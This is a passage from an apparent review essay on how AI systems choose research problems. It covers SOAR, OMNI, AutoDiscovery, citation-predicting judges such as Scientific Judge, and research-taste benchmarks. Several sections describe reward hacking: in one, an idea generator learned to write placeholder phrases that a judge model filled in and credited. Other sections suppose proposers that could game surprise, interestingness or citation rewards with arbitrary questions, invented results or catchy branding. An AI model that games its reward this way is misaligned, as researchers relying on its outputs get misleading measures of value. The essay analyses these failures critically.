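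Such weights would be easy to add, but someone would have to choose them. The reward for invented questions would then reflect that person's judgement without providing evidence that it was right. Weighting would also make the reward much noisier. If the solver attempts the important problem once, a success rate of 1% will look like no improvement 99 times out of 100.

The best argument for this arrangement is that choosing targets takes far less work than judging every problem. SOAR used 359 training targets from MATH to guide the writing of about 51,000 questions, roughly 140 per target. People can also judge a well-known open problem better than an obscure lemma that might help solve it. The choice needn't be exact, either, since questions SOAR developed for HARP also helped with OlympiadBench.

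This is a strong argument for using people's judgement sparingly, but the experiments don't test that judgement. Sundaram and colleagues, like Jana and colleagues, chose their targets from existing collections because models failed on them, not because anyone needed the solutions. With a fixed list, an important question that nobody thought to include also earns no reward unless working on it helps with a listed one. The list becomes outdated as the solver succeeds, a problem that Jana and colleagues leave for future work.

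Open research problems are harder to use as targets than competition problems with known answers. Some can still be checked, because a program can verify a proof or time an algorithm without a known solution. Sundaram and colleagues imagine a future model finding the intermediate lemmas that lead to a proof of a famous conjecture. But SOAR could detect small improvements only because it tested the solver on many similar problems, a few of which the solver sometimes got right. With a single open conjecture as the target, the measured improvement would stay at zero until the solver had already proved it. An engineer could use related theorems with known proofs as substitute targets, but would have to assume that progress on them carries over to the open problem.

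Many scientific questions, such as those that need a clinical trial, can't be checked even that way, and people may disagree about what counts as a good explanation of a disease. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that rewards in scientific discovery are often too sparse for direct training. They suggest having the proposer write intermediate goals, which would be scored on how achievable, novel and relevant they are. Someone would still have to specify what the goals should be relevant to, and a goal can be achievable and novel without being worth reaching.

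## OMNI and AutoDiscovery: interestingness and surprise as rewards

SOAR can reward progress only on problems that someone has already listed. OMNI and AutoDiscovery use no such list and try to directly score how interesting a problem is. OMNI asks a language model which tasks are worth learning, while AutoDiscovery looks for hypotheses whose test results contradict a language model's predictions.

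### Learning progress and its distractions

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a score called learning progress, the recent change in an agent's solve rate on a task. If the solve rate rises from 0.30 to 0.45, learning progress is 0.15. Learning progress is zero for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it never solves.

Their program keeps two running averages of the solve rate, one slower than the other, and measures the gap between them. A fall in the solve rate counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. The program gives more weight to changes at low solve rates, so the agent practices more on tasks it has only begun to learn.

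Unlike p(1 − p), learning progress doesn't reward guessing coin flips, but it can still reward endless variations of one task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Or suppose that an agent in a game is improving by 0.1 at making a stone pickaxe, and by 0.1 at each of nine wood-collecting tasks, with targets from two pieces to ten. If practice time is proportional to learning progress, the agent spends 90% of its time collecting wood, and once it can collect ten pieces, it can start learning to collect eleven.

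OMNI adds a language model as a filter. The model's prompt contains a description of the game, the tasks the agent already does well, some examples of good choices, and the goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The model then labels the other tasks interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the practice weight of every boring task by 0.001. If the model labels all nine wood tasks boring, their combined weight falls from 0.9 to 0.0009, and the pickaxe gets more than 99% of the practice.

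### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. The first, Crafter, is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its tasks included 15 interesting ones (such as making a stone pickaxe), 90 boring ones that required the same things in larger numbers, and 1,023 impossible ones. The second, BabyAI, is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions such as picking up an object or opening a door. The third, AI2-THOR, is a kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 wrote new ones along with code to check them.

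The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned once its solve rate reached 20% in the first two worlds or 60% in the kitchen.

| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter, interesting (of 15) | Crafter, interesting or boring (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
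| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

With the filter, the agent also learned more of the boring Crafter tasks, although it rarely practised them. An agent that is good at collecting wood can collect several pieces without special training, so the time spent on such variations was largely wasted.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle that always labelled tasks correctly, the results hardly changed. But they had made the boring tasks themselves, by repeating interesting ones and, in further tests, by combining or rewording them. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recognise redundant tasks, which is easier than recognising valuable ones. The kitchen result is also hard to attribute to interestingness, because the agent without the filter got random combinations of up to ten kitchen states, most of them too difficult,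 whereas GPT-4 chose the other agent's tasks after seeing what that agent could and couldn't do.

The filter can distinguish between tasks that have the same solve rate. Collecting nine pieces of wood and making a pickaxe can be equally hard to solve, for example, but only making the pickaxe adds a new skill. The filter is still used to judge exercises, though, rather than research problems.

### From interesting tasks to tasks that someone might request

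*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model create the world as well as the task. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the model writes code that builds the bridge, moves its segments, rewards a robot for progress, and ends the attempt if the robot falls. The system keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed to learn. The proposer's prompt includes only a few related tasks from this archive, so as a second check, a language model compares each new task with the most similar archived ones, and the system discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting.

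Faldor and colleagues compare this check to a researcher searching the literature before publishing. If used to choose research problems, the check might reject repeats of earlier experiments, which can be very valuable if many people rely on the results.

A more practical test of a task's interest is whether anyone would ask for it. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to assistants that operate software. Its proposer explores a set of apps and writes what its instructions call "a real request a person would actually make". Before it begins, another model surveys the apps and decides how to divide the tasks among them, with instructions to consider how much real people use each area rather than how many operations the software offers. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, this model gave 22% of tasks to music, 18% to to-do lists and 17% to shared expenses.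 One resulting task was to text everyone named in a note about a recent dinner and tell them what they owed.

Daedalus still requires tasks of the right difficulty. When the solver fails, another model writes advice based on the failed attempt, and the solver tries again with that advice. Daedalus keeps the advice only if the solver fails at least once and then succeeds three times in a row. If the solver never fails, the proposer makes the task harder, and if it fails eight times, the proposer makes the task easier. The solver's parameters never change, but it can use the saved advice in later tasks.

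This raised the success rate from 44.3% to 60.2% on AppWorld, from 57.5% to 67.5% on a customer-service benchmark, and from 31.7% to 36.0% on business workflows. Nine models ranked in much the same order on the invented tasks as on AppWorld's own test, with 34 of 36 pairs matching, so the two probably exercise similar skills. Edy and colleagues didn't test the system without the instruction to write realistic requests. Adding the survey cut the cost of building the memory by about 40%. The success rate also rose from 57.9% to 60.2%, but this gain was about as large as its uncertainty.

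Unlike a solve rate or OMNI's filter, the instruction refers to a person who wants the task done. But that person is imaginary, and the proposer's estimate of what people want comes from its training text. The standard also suits everyday tasks better than research, because people can't request an answer to a question that nobody has thought of.

### Surprise as a change in belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, consider interest too subjective to automate, since even human reviewers often disagree about it. They reward surprise instead, partly because earlier research had found that improbable hypotheses often have more scientific impact. Their system receives a dataset and no research question. For each hypothesis, it does the following:

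1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about the outcome.
2. The model answers 30 times, with some randomness, whether the hypothesis is true or false.
3. The system writes and runs a Python program to test the hypothesis.
4. The model answers the question another 30 times, now with the results in view.

Let k₀ be the number of "true" answers before the test and k₁ the number after it. Agarwal and colleagues represent the model's belief as a probability θ that the data support the hypothesis, and its uncertainty about θ as a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with mean a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a and b grow. The distributions before and after the test are

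P(θ) = Beta(1 + k₀, 31 − k₀)

P(θ | data) = Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 61 − k₀ − k₁).

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

∫ P(θ | data) ln[P(θ | data) / P(θ)] dθ.

It is zero if the distributions are identical and large if the second favours values that the first made very unlikely.

The second distribution includes the first 30 answers because new evidence tends to override a language model's earlier beliefs. GPT-4o gave an average belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave an average of 0.51, while combining them with the earlier answers gave 0.74.

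In the original system, a hypothesis gets a reward of 1 if the average belief moves from one side of 0.5 to the other and 0 otherwise, so the size of the surprise doesn't affect the search. The hypotheses and counts below are invented.

| Hypothesis | "True" before | "True" after | Average belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taller players score more points | 24 | 3 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 7.6 | 1 |
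| A library lends more books on Tuesdays than on Thursdays | 16 | 13 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.24 | 1 |
| A common drug shortens hospital stays | 30 | 1 | 0.97 → 0.52 | 18.0 | 0 |

The library result earns the full reward for a tiny change of belief, while the drug result earns nothing for a huge one. This is because, under the formulas, an average belief that starts above 0.5 falls to 0.5 or less only when k₀ + k₁ is at most 30. The stronger the initial belief, the more "false" answers are needed after the test to reverse it. A hypothesis with 24 "true" answers before the test must have no more than six afterwards, and one with 30 must have none.

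In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this reward with one that grows with the change in average belief. The changes in the table are 0.33, 0.05 and 0.45, so the drug result would now come first. The team also replaced the true-or-false question with a five-option scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that is only moderately confident can still answer "true" almost every time. A sixth option lets the model decline to answer, which separates ignorance from conflicting evidence.

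### What the search found and what people thought of it

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branch to extend. It chooses branches by their average reward so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely visited. To write a new hypothesis, the model reads the experiments and results along the chosen branch.

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four alternatives: writing each hypothesis independently, following a single line of experiments, always extending the most rewarding branch, and keeping only the best eight hypotheses at each level. With GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than the alternatives and did best on 17 datasets. But with the reasoning model o4-mini, always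 extending the most rewarding branch worked equally well, so the choice of search method may matter less for stronger models.

AutoDiscovery also ran the search with three other rewards, based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject then rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three raters per hypothesis.

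| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Comparing beliefs before and after a test clearly predicts human surprise much better than asking a model whether it is surprised. (The overall figure of 0.67 is oddly higher than the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data, which range from 0.62 to 0.66, but the gap is large either way.)

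The ratings in the other two columns barely vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. The ratings are equally consistent with a less favourable conclusion, that surprising hypotheses were no more useful than the rest. The survey can't settle this, because raters typically spent only 20 minutes on a set of 20 hypotheses, which is little time to judge the scientific value of each.

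### What surprise rewards

Surprise depends on what the answer to a question is, while a solve rate measures only how often a solver gets it right. A competent solver could run all three analyses in the invented table correctly every time, in which case a learnability reward would be zero for each. Surprise distinguishes results that would change someone's beliefs from results that would confirm them, and changing beliefs is part of what makes research valuable.

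Surprise is only part of importance, since an expected result can matter a great deal. Most mathematicians believed Fermat's Last Theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it, so the proof barely changed their belief that it was true. A trial confirming that a vaccine is safe may surprise nobody and still protect millions of people.

The measure also depends on what the model already believes, so a poorly informed model would find textbook facts surprising. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to people. They suggest using citations and other information from the literature to narrow the gap, which they expect to shrink as models learn more.

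Mistakes can also produce surprising results. Agarwal and colleagues report that the model sometimes invents attributes that aren't in the dataset, which can lead to spurious findings. Two annotators judged that the code faithfully implemented about 98% of a sample of 175 experiments, but errors will make up a larger share of the reported surprises than of all the experiments. For example, if 2% of 500 tests contained a bug, every bug produced a surprising result, and the search reported 100 surprises, 10 of those 100 would be false.

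In most of the surprising cases, the model had predicted that the data would support a hypothesis, and they didn't. In a small dataset, this may only mean that there were too few observations to detect a real effect. One of the example analyses in Agarwal and colleagues' paper uses data from 80 brain donors.

A proposer trained to maximise surprise could also ask about arbitrary facts. If the model leans only slightly towards yes or no on whether a library is busier on Tuesdays, a clear result will contradict it about half the time and earn the original reward. Even under the revised reward, a move from 15 "true" answers to 30 changes the average belief by 0.24, almost three-quarters as much as the result about basketball players. AutoDiscovery doesn't train its proposer, and a search over 500 hypotheses optimises for surprise only moderately, so the experiments don't show how serious this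 problem would be with a trained proposer.

Zhang and colleagues expect the same problem with OMNI's filter. They predict that a task generator trained to satisfy the filter would eventually produce tasks that it misclassifies as interesting, and they suggest correcting it with new human ratings. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer was also trained to satisfy the Guide, and the Guide worked partly because people had already found the main exploit.

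### Measures of interest in mathematics

Mathematicians' choices offer a more direct test of such scores. Programs that invent mathematics have needed some measure of interest for decades, because a computer can generate far more definitions and conjectures than anyone would want. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds on HR, a program from 2000 with several hand-written measures of interest. The last column of the table applies these measures to the concept of a prime number in a hypothetical theory of 50 concepts. In this example, the program took five steps to define primes, tested the numbers from 1 to 10, and used primes in ten other concepts.

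| Measure | Formula | Primes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Concepts with the same examples ÷ all concepts | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of inputs and outputs | 1/1 = 1 |
| Productivity | Concepts built from it ÷ all concepts | 10/50 = 0.2 |
| Applicability | Examples ÷ (examples + non-examples) | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ steps needed to define it | 1/5 = 0.2 |

In Tsoukalas and colleagues' novelty formula, a lower value means a more novel concept. Productivity, which measures reuse within the program's own theory, comes closest to importance.

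Over 64 rounds, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write new scoring programs, keep the best and combine them. Each program guided a search that started from a few definitions and built new concepts and conjectures. The program's score was the number of items its search rediscovered from a fixed set, either 180 items in elementary number theory, taken from a textbook, or 67 about finite fields.

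Starting from basic arithmetic, choosing at random led to an average of 4.4 rediscovered items in a 60-second run, and choosing by comprehensibility, the best hand-written measure, led to 8.6. The best evolved programs averaged 22.4, or 24.0 when the language model could also save useful code for reuse. Saving code made no clear difference, and it lowered the averages from the other two starting points. Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt averaged 6.5, so a language model's first idea of what makes mathematics interesting wasn't much use here.

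Some of the evolved programs still scored the concept of equality far too high. The concept was useful early on, but these programs then filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. The standard for what counted as interesting also came from a textbook. A program that excels at rediscovering a textbook's contents may be unable to recognize which new results are worth adding, and a fixed set of known results can't test that ability.

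Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested several scores against mathematicians' choices. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of theorems in Lean, mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Gangloff measured how often each score ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield, which a random score would do 50% of the time. Proof length divided by statement length, the basis of Dong and Ma's elegance filter, ranked the main result higher 68.5% of the time. A weighted combination of features of the statement, the proof and the results it depends on reached 78.3%. A language model that saw only the statement reached 75.9%, and adding its rating to the weighted combination raised the combination's result to 81.3%.

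This is good evidence that interest is partly predictable and that no single formula captures it. It also supports the suspicion that a language model inherits established tastes. When the model could also read the proofs, it performed about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and beat them only on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. Gangloff attributes that advantage to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. A new question can't be in the canon yet. But the model did not depend on having seen particular papers, since it was better at picking out the main theorems of papers posted after its release than those of older papers.

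The scores were less reliable for choosing among similar statements, which a proposer has to do constantly. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, versus 26% for a random choice. The features did better only when they included the text before the theorem in its file, which people had written to lead up to it. Without that text, they were barely better than chance at rejecting a kind of variant absent from training.

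Definitions were even harder to rank. The judge's ratings ranked a main definition above another definition only 54.9% of the time, and features available at the time of writing did so 60.9% of the time. The most accurate measure, at 67.7%, was how much later work used the definition, but no one can measure that when deciding whether to write it. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

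## Scientific Judge: citations as a measure of importance

Citations, like Gangloff's measure of later use, show which work other researchers used, but they become available only long after someone chose the problem. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model called Scientific Judge to predict citations from a paper's title and abstract. They used its predictions to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. This reward depends on what a research community is likely to take up, not on what the model can solve.

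### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Raw citation counts favour older papers and larger fields. Tong and colleagues therefore compared each paper only with others from the same subfield and about the same date. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They kept a pair only if the two papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, they could pair a paper that had 40 citations with one that had 25, but not with one that had 30. This gave them 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

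The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. It is trained with GRPO, making eight attempts at each pair, which are scored against the citation record instead of by a verifier.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers absent from the training data. The citation counts in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least 50%. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times to score. Guessing at random would score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model.

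| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show which is better, so strong language models can already predict fairly well what gets cited. Some of Qwen's improvement may come from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which an untrained model often fails to do. One small model scored 5.3% before training, far worse than guessing.

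A model might have memorized how famous an old paper became. Testing on 2025 papers helps rule this out, especially those that appeared after Qwen3-30B's release. On 194 pairs from September to December, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues collected these citation counts in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early attention, which may differ from lasting influence.

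The judge's training carried over partly to other subjects. A version trained only on computer science improved from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, though training on all fields did better in both. The gain in biology was nine pairs. The peer-review result is less impressive than it looks, because Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of submissions to a machine-learning conference. The two papers in a typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so the judge only had to tell very good papers from very bad ones.

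The judge isn't told who wrote a paper, but it could still favour famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To check this, Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfields and quarter, and on another 245 pairs with closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so reputation and topic can't explain the whole improvement, though they do explain some of the judge's choices. In one example, the judge correctly picked Google's report on Gemini 2.5, whose title revealed the laboratory, over a paper about a tool for extracting information from text, and gave "brand power" as one of its reasons.

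### Rewarding ideas that win comparisons

The idea generator, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. An imaginary paper has no citations, so the judge has to supply the reward. The generator writes G ideas for each starting paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate,

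rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ s(i, j),

where the sum runs over the other ideas j, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge expects idea i to get more citations than idea j and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the starting paper presents a model for reading chest X-rays, and the generator writes four ideas. The judge makes six comparisons, with the invented results below. The last column is each idea's advantage before GRPO rescales it.

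| Idea | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software library for all kinds of medical scan | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A larger public collection of X-rays | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| A method for one rare lung disease | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| A repeat of the original study at another hospital | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training would make ideas like the library more likely and ideas like the repeat study less likely. The judge's citation predictions could be correct, since widely used software collects many citations. But if the original result was wrong and hospitals were relying on it, the repeat study would be the most valuable of the four.

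The average win rate is always one half, so four useless ideas earn the same total as four excellent ones. But the scheme always gives the generator something to learn from, because four ideas can't share six wins equally, nor can any even number of ideas split their wins equally. A learnability reward, by contrast, gives no signal when every problem is too hard.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone can do the research, which is the opposite of learnability's weakness. The generator writes an abstract as if the work were finished, so an abstract announcing a cure for cancer might win every comparison. Tong and colleagues leave assessing feasibility to future work.

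The generator was trained on 4,000 starting papers from 2025, with eight ideas for each and a 4-billion-parameter judge. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% of another 200 based on papers from later months. Against ideas written by the three evaluators, it won 54.2% of comparisons on average, up from about 30% before training. It still lost most of its comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro.

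Most of this improvement didn't require training on citations. A generator rewarded by an untrained 4-billion-parameter judge won 73.0% and 70.5% of the same comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The generator may have learned mainly to write the kind of abstract that language models prefer.

No person judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The evaluators also made the same prediction as the judge, which paper would have more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but published abstracts usually describe work that someone has done. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the generator's abstract reports better results from a new training method that nobody had tested. Gemini 3 Pro preferred this idea partly because it was "better-branded". A generator can win such comparisons by inventing stronger results or a catchier name, neither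 of which makes the research more valuable.

### How well citations track importance

These experiments are good evidence that models can predict citations. They don't test whether citations track importance, or whether rewarding a system for predicted citations would lead it to important work.

There is a reasonable case for using citations as a proxy for importance. Researchers have produced millions of them, even in fields where no program can check an answer. Experts' preferences between research proposals are a more direct signal, but they are far scarcer. A citation count also combines many people's decisions, so one eccentric person has little influence and one model can't easily change the result. Many citations also reflect real use. Scientific Judge correctly favoured a paper on the theory of a family of quantum algorithms and one that introduced a widely used method for identifying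 particles in collider data. These papers are important in the way Hamming's elegant method was, because other people built on them.

Researchers also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with the size of the contribution. One pair compared an overview of the design of YOLOv11, a popular model for detecting objects in images, with a paper that introduced a benchmark and a new method for a less fashionable problem. The 30-billion-parameter judge chose the second paper because it contributed something new, but this counted as a mistake because the overview had more citations. Training on pairs like this one would teach a judge to prefer popularity to originality.

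Citations can also arrive late. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few at first and become highly influential later. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely overlooked them until 1900. A judge trained on citation counts from 1890 would have learned to rank work like his near the bottom. Counting citations later would reduce this problem but leave the judge with no data on recent research.

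New kinds of work may be at a disadvantage early on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel ones got lower scores. This is only indirect evidence about citations, because evaluators and citing authors make different decisions. The evidence about evaluators is also mixed. The same paper describes a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not. If that pattern is general, replacing human judgement with a model's could put novel work at a greater disadvantage.

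Even if each citation reflected real use, papers could gain citations while science as a whole explored less. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to find the 310,957 that applied AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't.

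Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't measure a change over time, though the abstract describes AI as shrinking the range of topics by that amount. It also depends on the single farthest paper in each batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate measure of how evenly papers were spread across topics.

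The amount of available data seemed to be a major reason for the concentration, while a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI to study it. This looks like the streetlight effect. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests they built on one another less often.

The study is limited as evidence about AI that chooses its own problems, because most of the papers used older machine-learning tools and people decided what to study. Hao and colleagues can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, and they note that concentrated effort can help with replication and practical solutions. The papers citing any one AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper. Still, the study shows why a reward that scores each idea separately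 could be misleading. A thousand agents could all earn high rewards for variations on one popular topic.

### What happens when a model optimises the prediction

Scientific Thinker's reward comes from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads a short text, not from actual citations. It is much easier for a model to change that judge's predictions than to change how often people cite a paper, so the fact that citations come from many independent people gives little protection against reward hacking.

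*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an idea generator that learned to exploit its reward. The reward came from a judge model that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. The generator learned to write incomplete placeholder phrases instead of ideas, and the judge used the abstract to fill in the missing idea in its own reasoning, then gave the generator credit. More careful instructions and discussion among several judge models were meant to reduce such tricks. Scientific Judge has no reference abstract to copy from, so this trick wouldn't work on it, but invented results might. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers about experiments that never took place.

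Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to make the evaluation less circular. They trained a reward model on more than 100,000 computer science papers to predict how well cited an idea would be, given the research goal it served. They then compared the trained generator's ideas with ideas researchers had published on the same goals, giving weight to how well cited those papers were. The generator's ideas had higher estimated impact than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Comparing ideas with real papers is a better test than asking models to choose between two imaginary ones. But the estimate is still based on citations, so it can't show that the ideas were important in any other sense.

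The problem could become harder to correct if many systems pursued the same signal. Liu and colleagues model this for peer review, where authors choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. An author's advantage from writing for acceptance is α + βy, where y is the share of superficial reviews. If, for example, α is −0.2 and β is 0.5, authors do better by exploring until 40% of reviews are superficial, and better by writing for acceptance beyond that. If low-effort papers also add to reviewers' workload, superficial reviewing becomes more attractive, and the community can settle into a state where the two habits sustain each other.

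This is a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, and it doesn't show that any field is in such a state. A similar loop could form around citations if AI agents came to write a large share of papers. The agents would then also supply many of the citations, so citation counts would no longer combine the decisions of many independent people.

### Citation speed, composite scores and agreement with the field

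Other tests of research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, use other signals from the research community. *TastyBench* uses citation speed, the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's total citations over its first 15 months. A paper that gains ten citations every month scores 10. The test covers 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models in late 2025, all predicted the ranking poorly when they compared short summaries of the papers' main ideas. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525, where 1 would be perfect, when given full introductions and methods sections.

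This result suggests that citations are harder to predict among successful papers on one subject. It is consistent with Tong and colleagues' result, because their pairs had large citation gaps and came from a much wider range of papers. Scientific Thinker's eight ideas all start from the same paper, so many of its judge's comparisons may be this hard. As a reward, citation speed would favour methods that many researchers can adopt immediately, and it would penalise papers that are recognised slowly even more than a total count does.

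A composite score might seem safer than citations alone. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 300 papers from six disciplines on seven components. The table shows how a 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms gets its total score.

| Component | Weight | Paper's score (of 100) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% | 51.6 | 15.2 |
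| Journal prestige | 15.3% | 57.6 | 8.8 |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% | 44.5 | 5.7 |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% | 35.3 | 4.2 |
| Distance in meaning from earlier work | 11.6% | 34.4 | 4.0 |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Break with existing literature | 8.9% | 79.2 | 7.1 |
| Total | | | 46.4 |

The same paper could have gained up to 8.7 points by listing a very large international team, without any change to the physics. Making it as disruptive as possible would have added only 1.8 points. Rewarding a proposer with this index would therefore give it an incentive to recruit co-authors.

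The weights don't provide much independent evidence of importance either. Gao and colleagues set them according to how well each component predicted citations and journal prestige for 998 quantum physics papers, and applied them to every discipline, including medicine and finance. They acknowledge that the weights may not transfer.

Without tools, ten leading models scored between 16 and 30 out of 100 at estimating the index. With tools for looking up citation counts, journals and authors, the best score rose to 51.8. Those records don't exist for an unpublished idea, so the scores without tools are the better guide to how models would judge proposals. The models' estimates of the components for new concepts, distance from earlier work, and disruption had almost no correlation with the true values, with or without tools.

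In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether models propose the research that a field goes on to publish. They gave agents the literature through 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. One score measures overlap in references. If two papers each cite 30 works and share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 50 distinct works, or 0.2. Another score measures agreement on the problem, the motivation, the approach and other parts of an idea, with more credit for rarer kinds of agreement. The human level on each score is how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas.

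Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the right problems but not the right approaches, which their figures only partly support. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was assigned a topic in machine-learning systems, its proposals matched the problem of 1.8% of the 2026 papers and the approach of 0.1%. The human levels were 28.3% and 4.0%, so the agents rarely chose the same problems as people or the same approaches.

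A proposal that matches nothing might still be a good idea the field has missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which.

| Documents | Overall rating (of 100) | Expected success (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All 2026 papers | 49.5 | 70.7 |
| Proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that matched none | 37.9 | 46.6 |

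They take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than overlooked opportunities. But the overall ratings differ very little, and expected success is closer to tractability than to importance, since a safe project is more likely to succeed than an ambitious one. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores.

Comparing the models gives a stronger reason not to reward agreement with the field. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, and its proposals got the highest, 46.9. Choosing between the two by agreement would have selected the worse one. An agent with a perfect agreement score would also propose only what researchers were about to do anyway. It might bring their results forward by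 a few months, but it would earn nothing for proposing an important question that the field had ignored.

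## TASTE: models and researchers judging AI safety proposals

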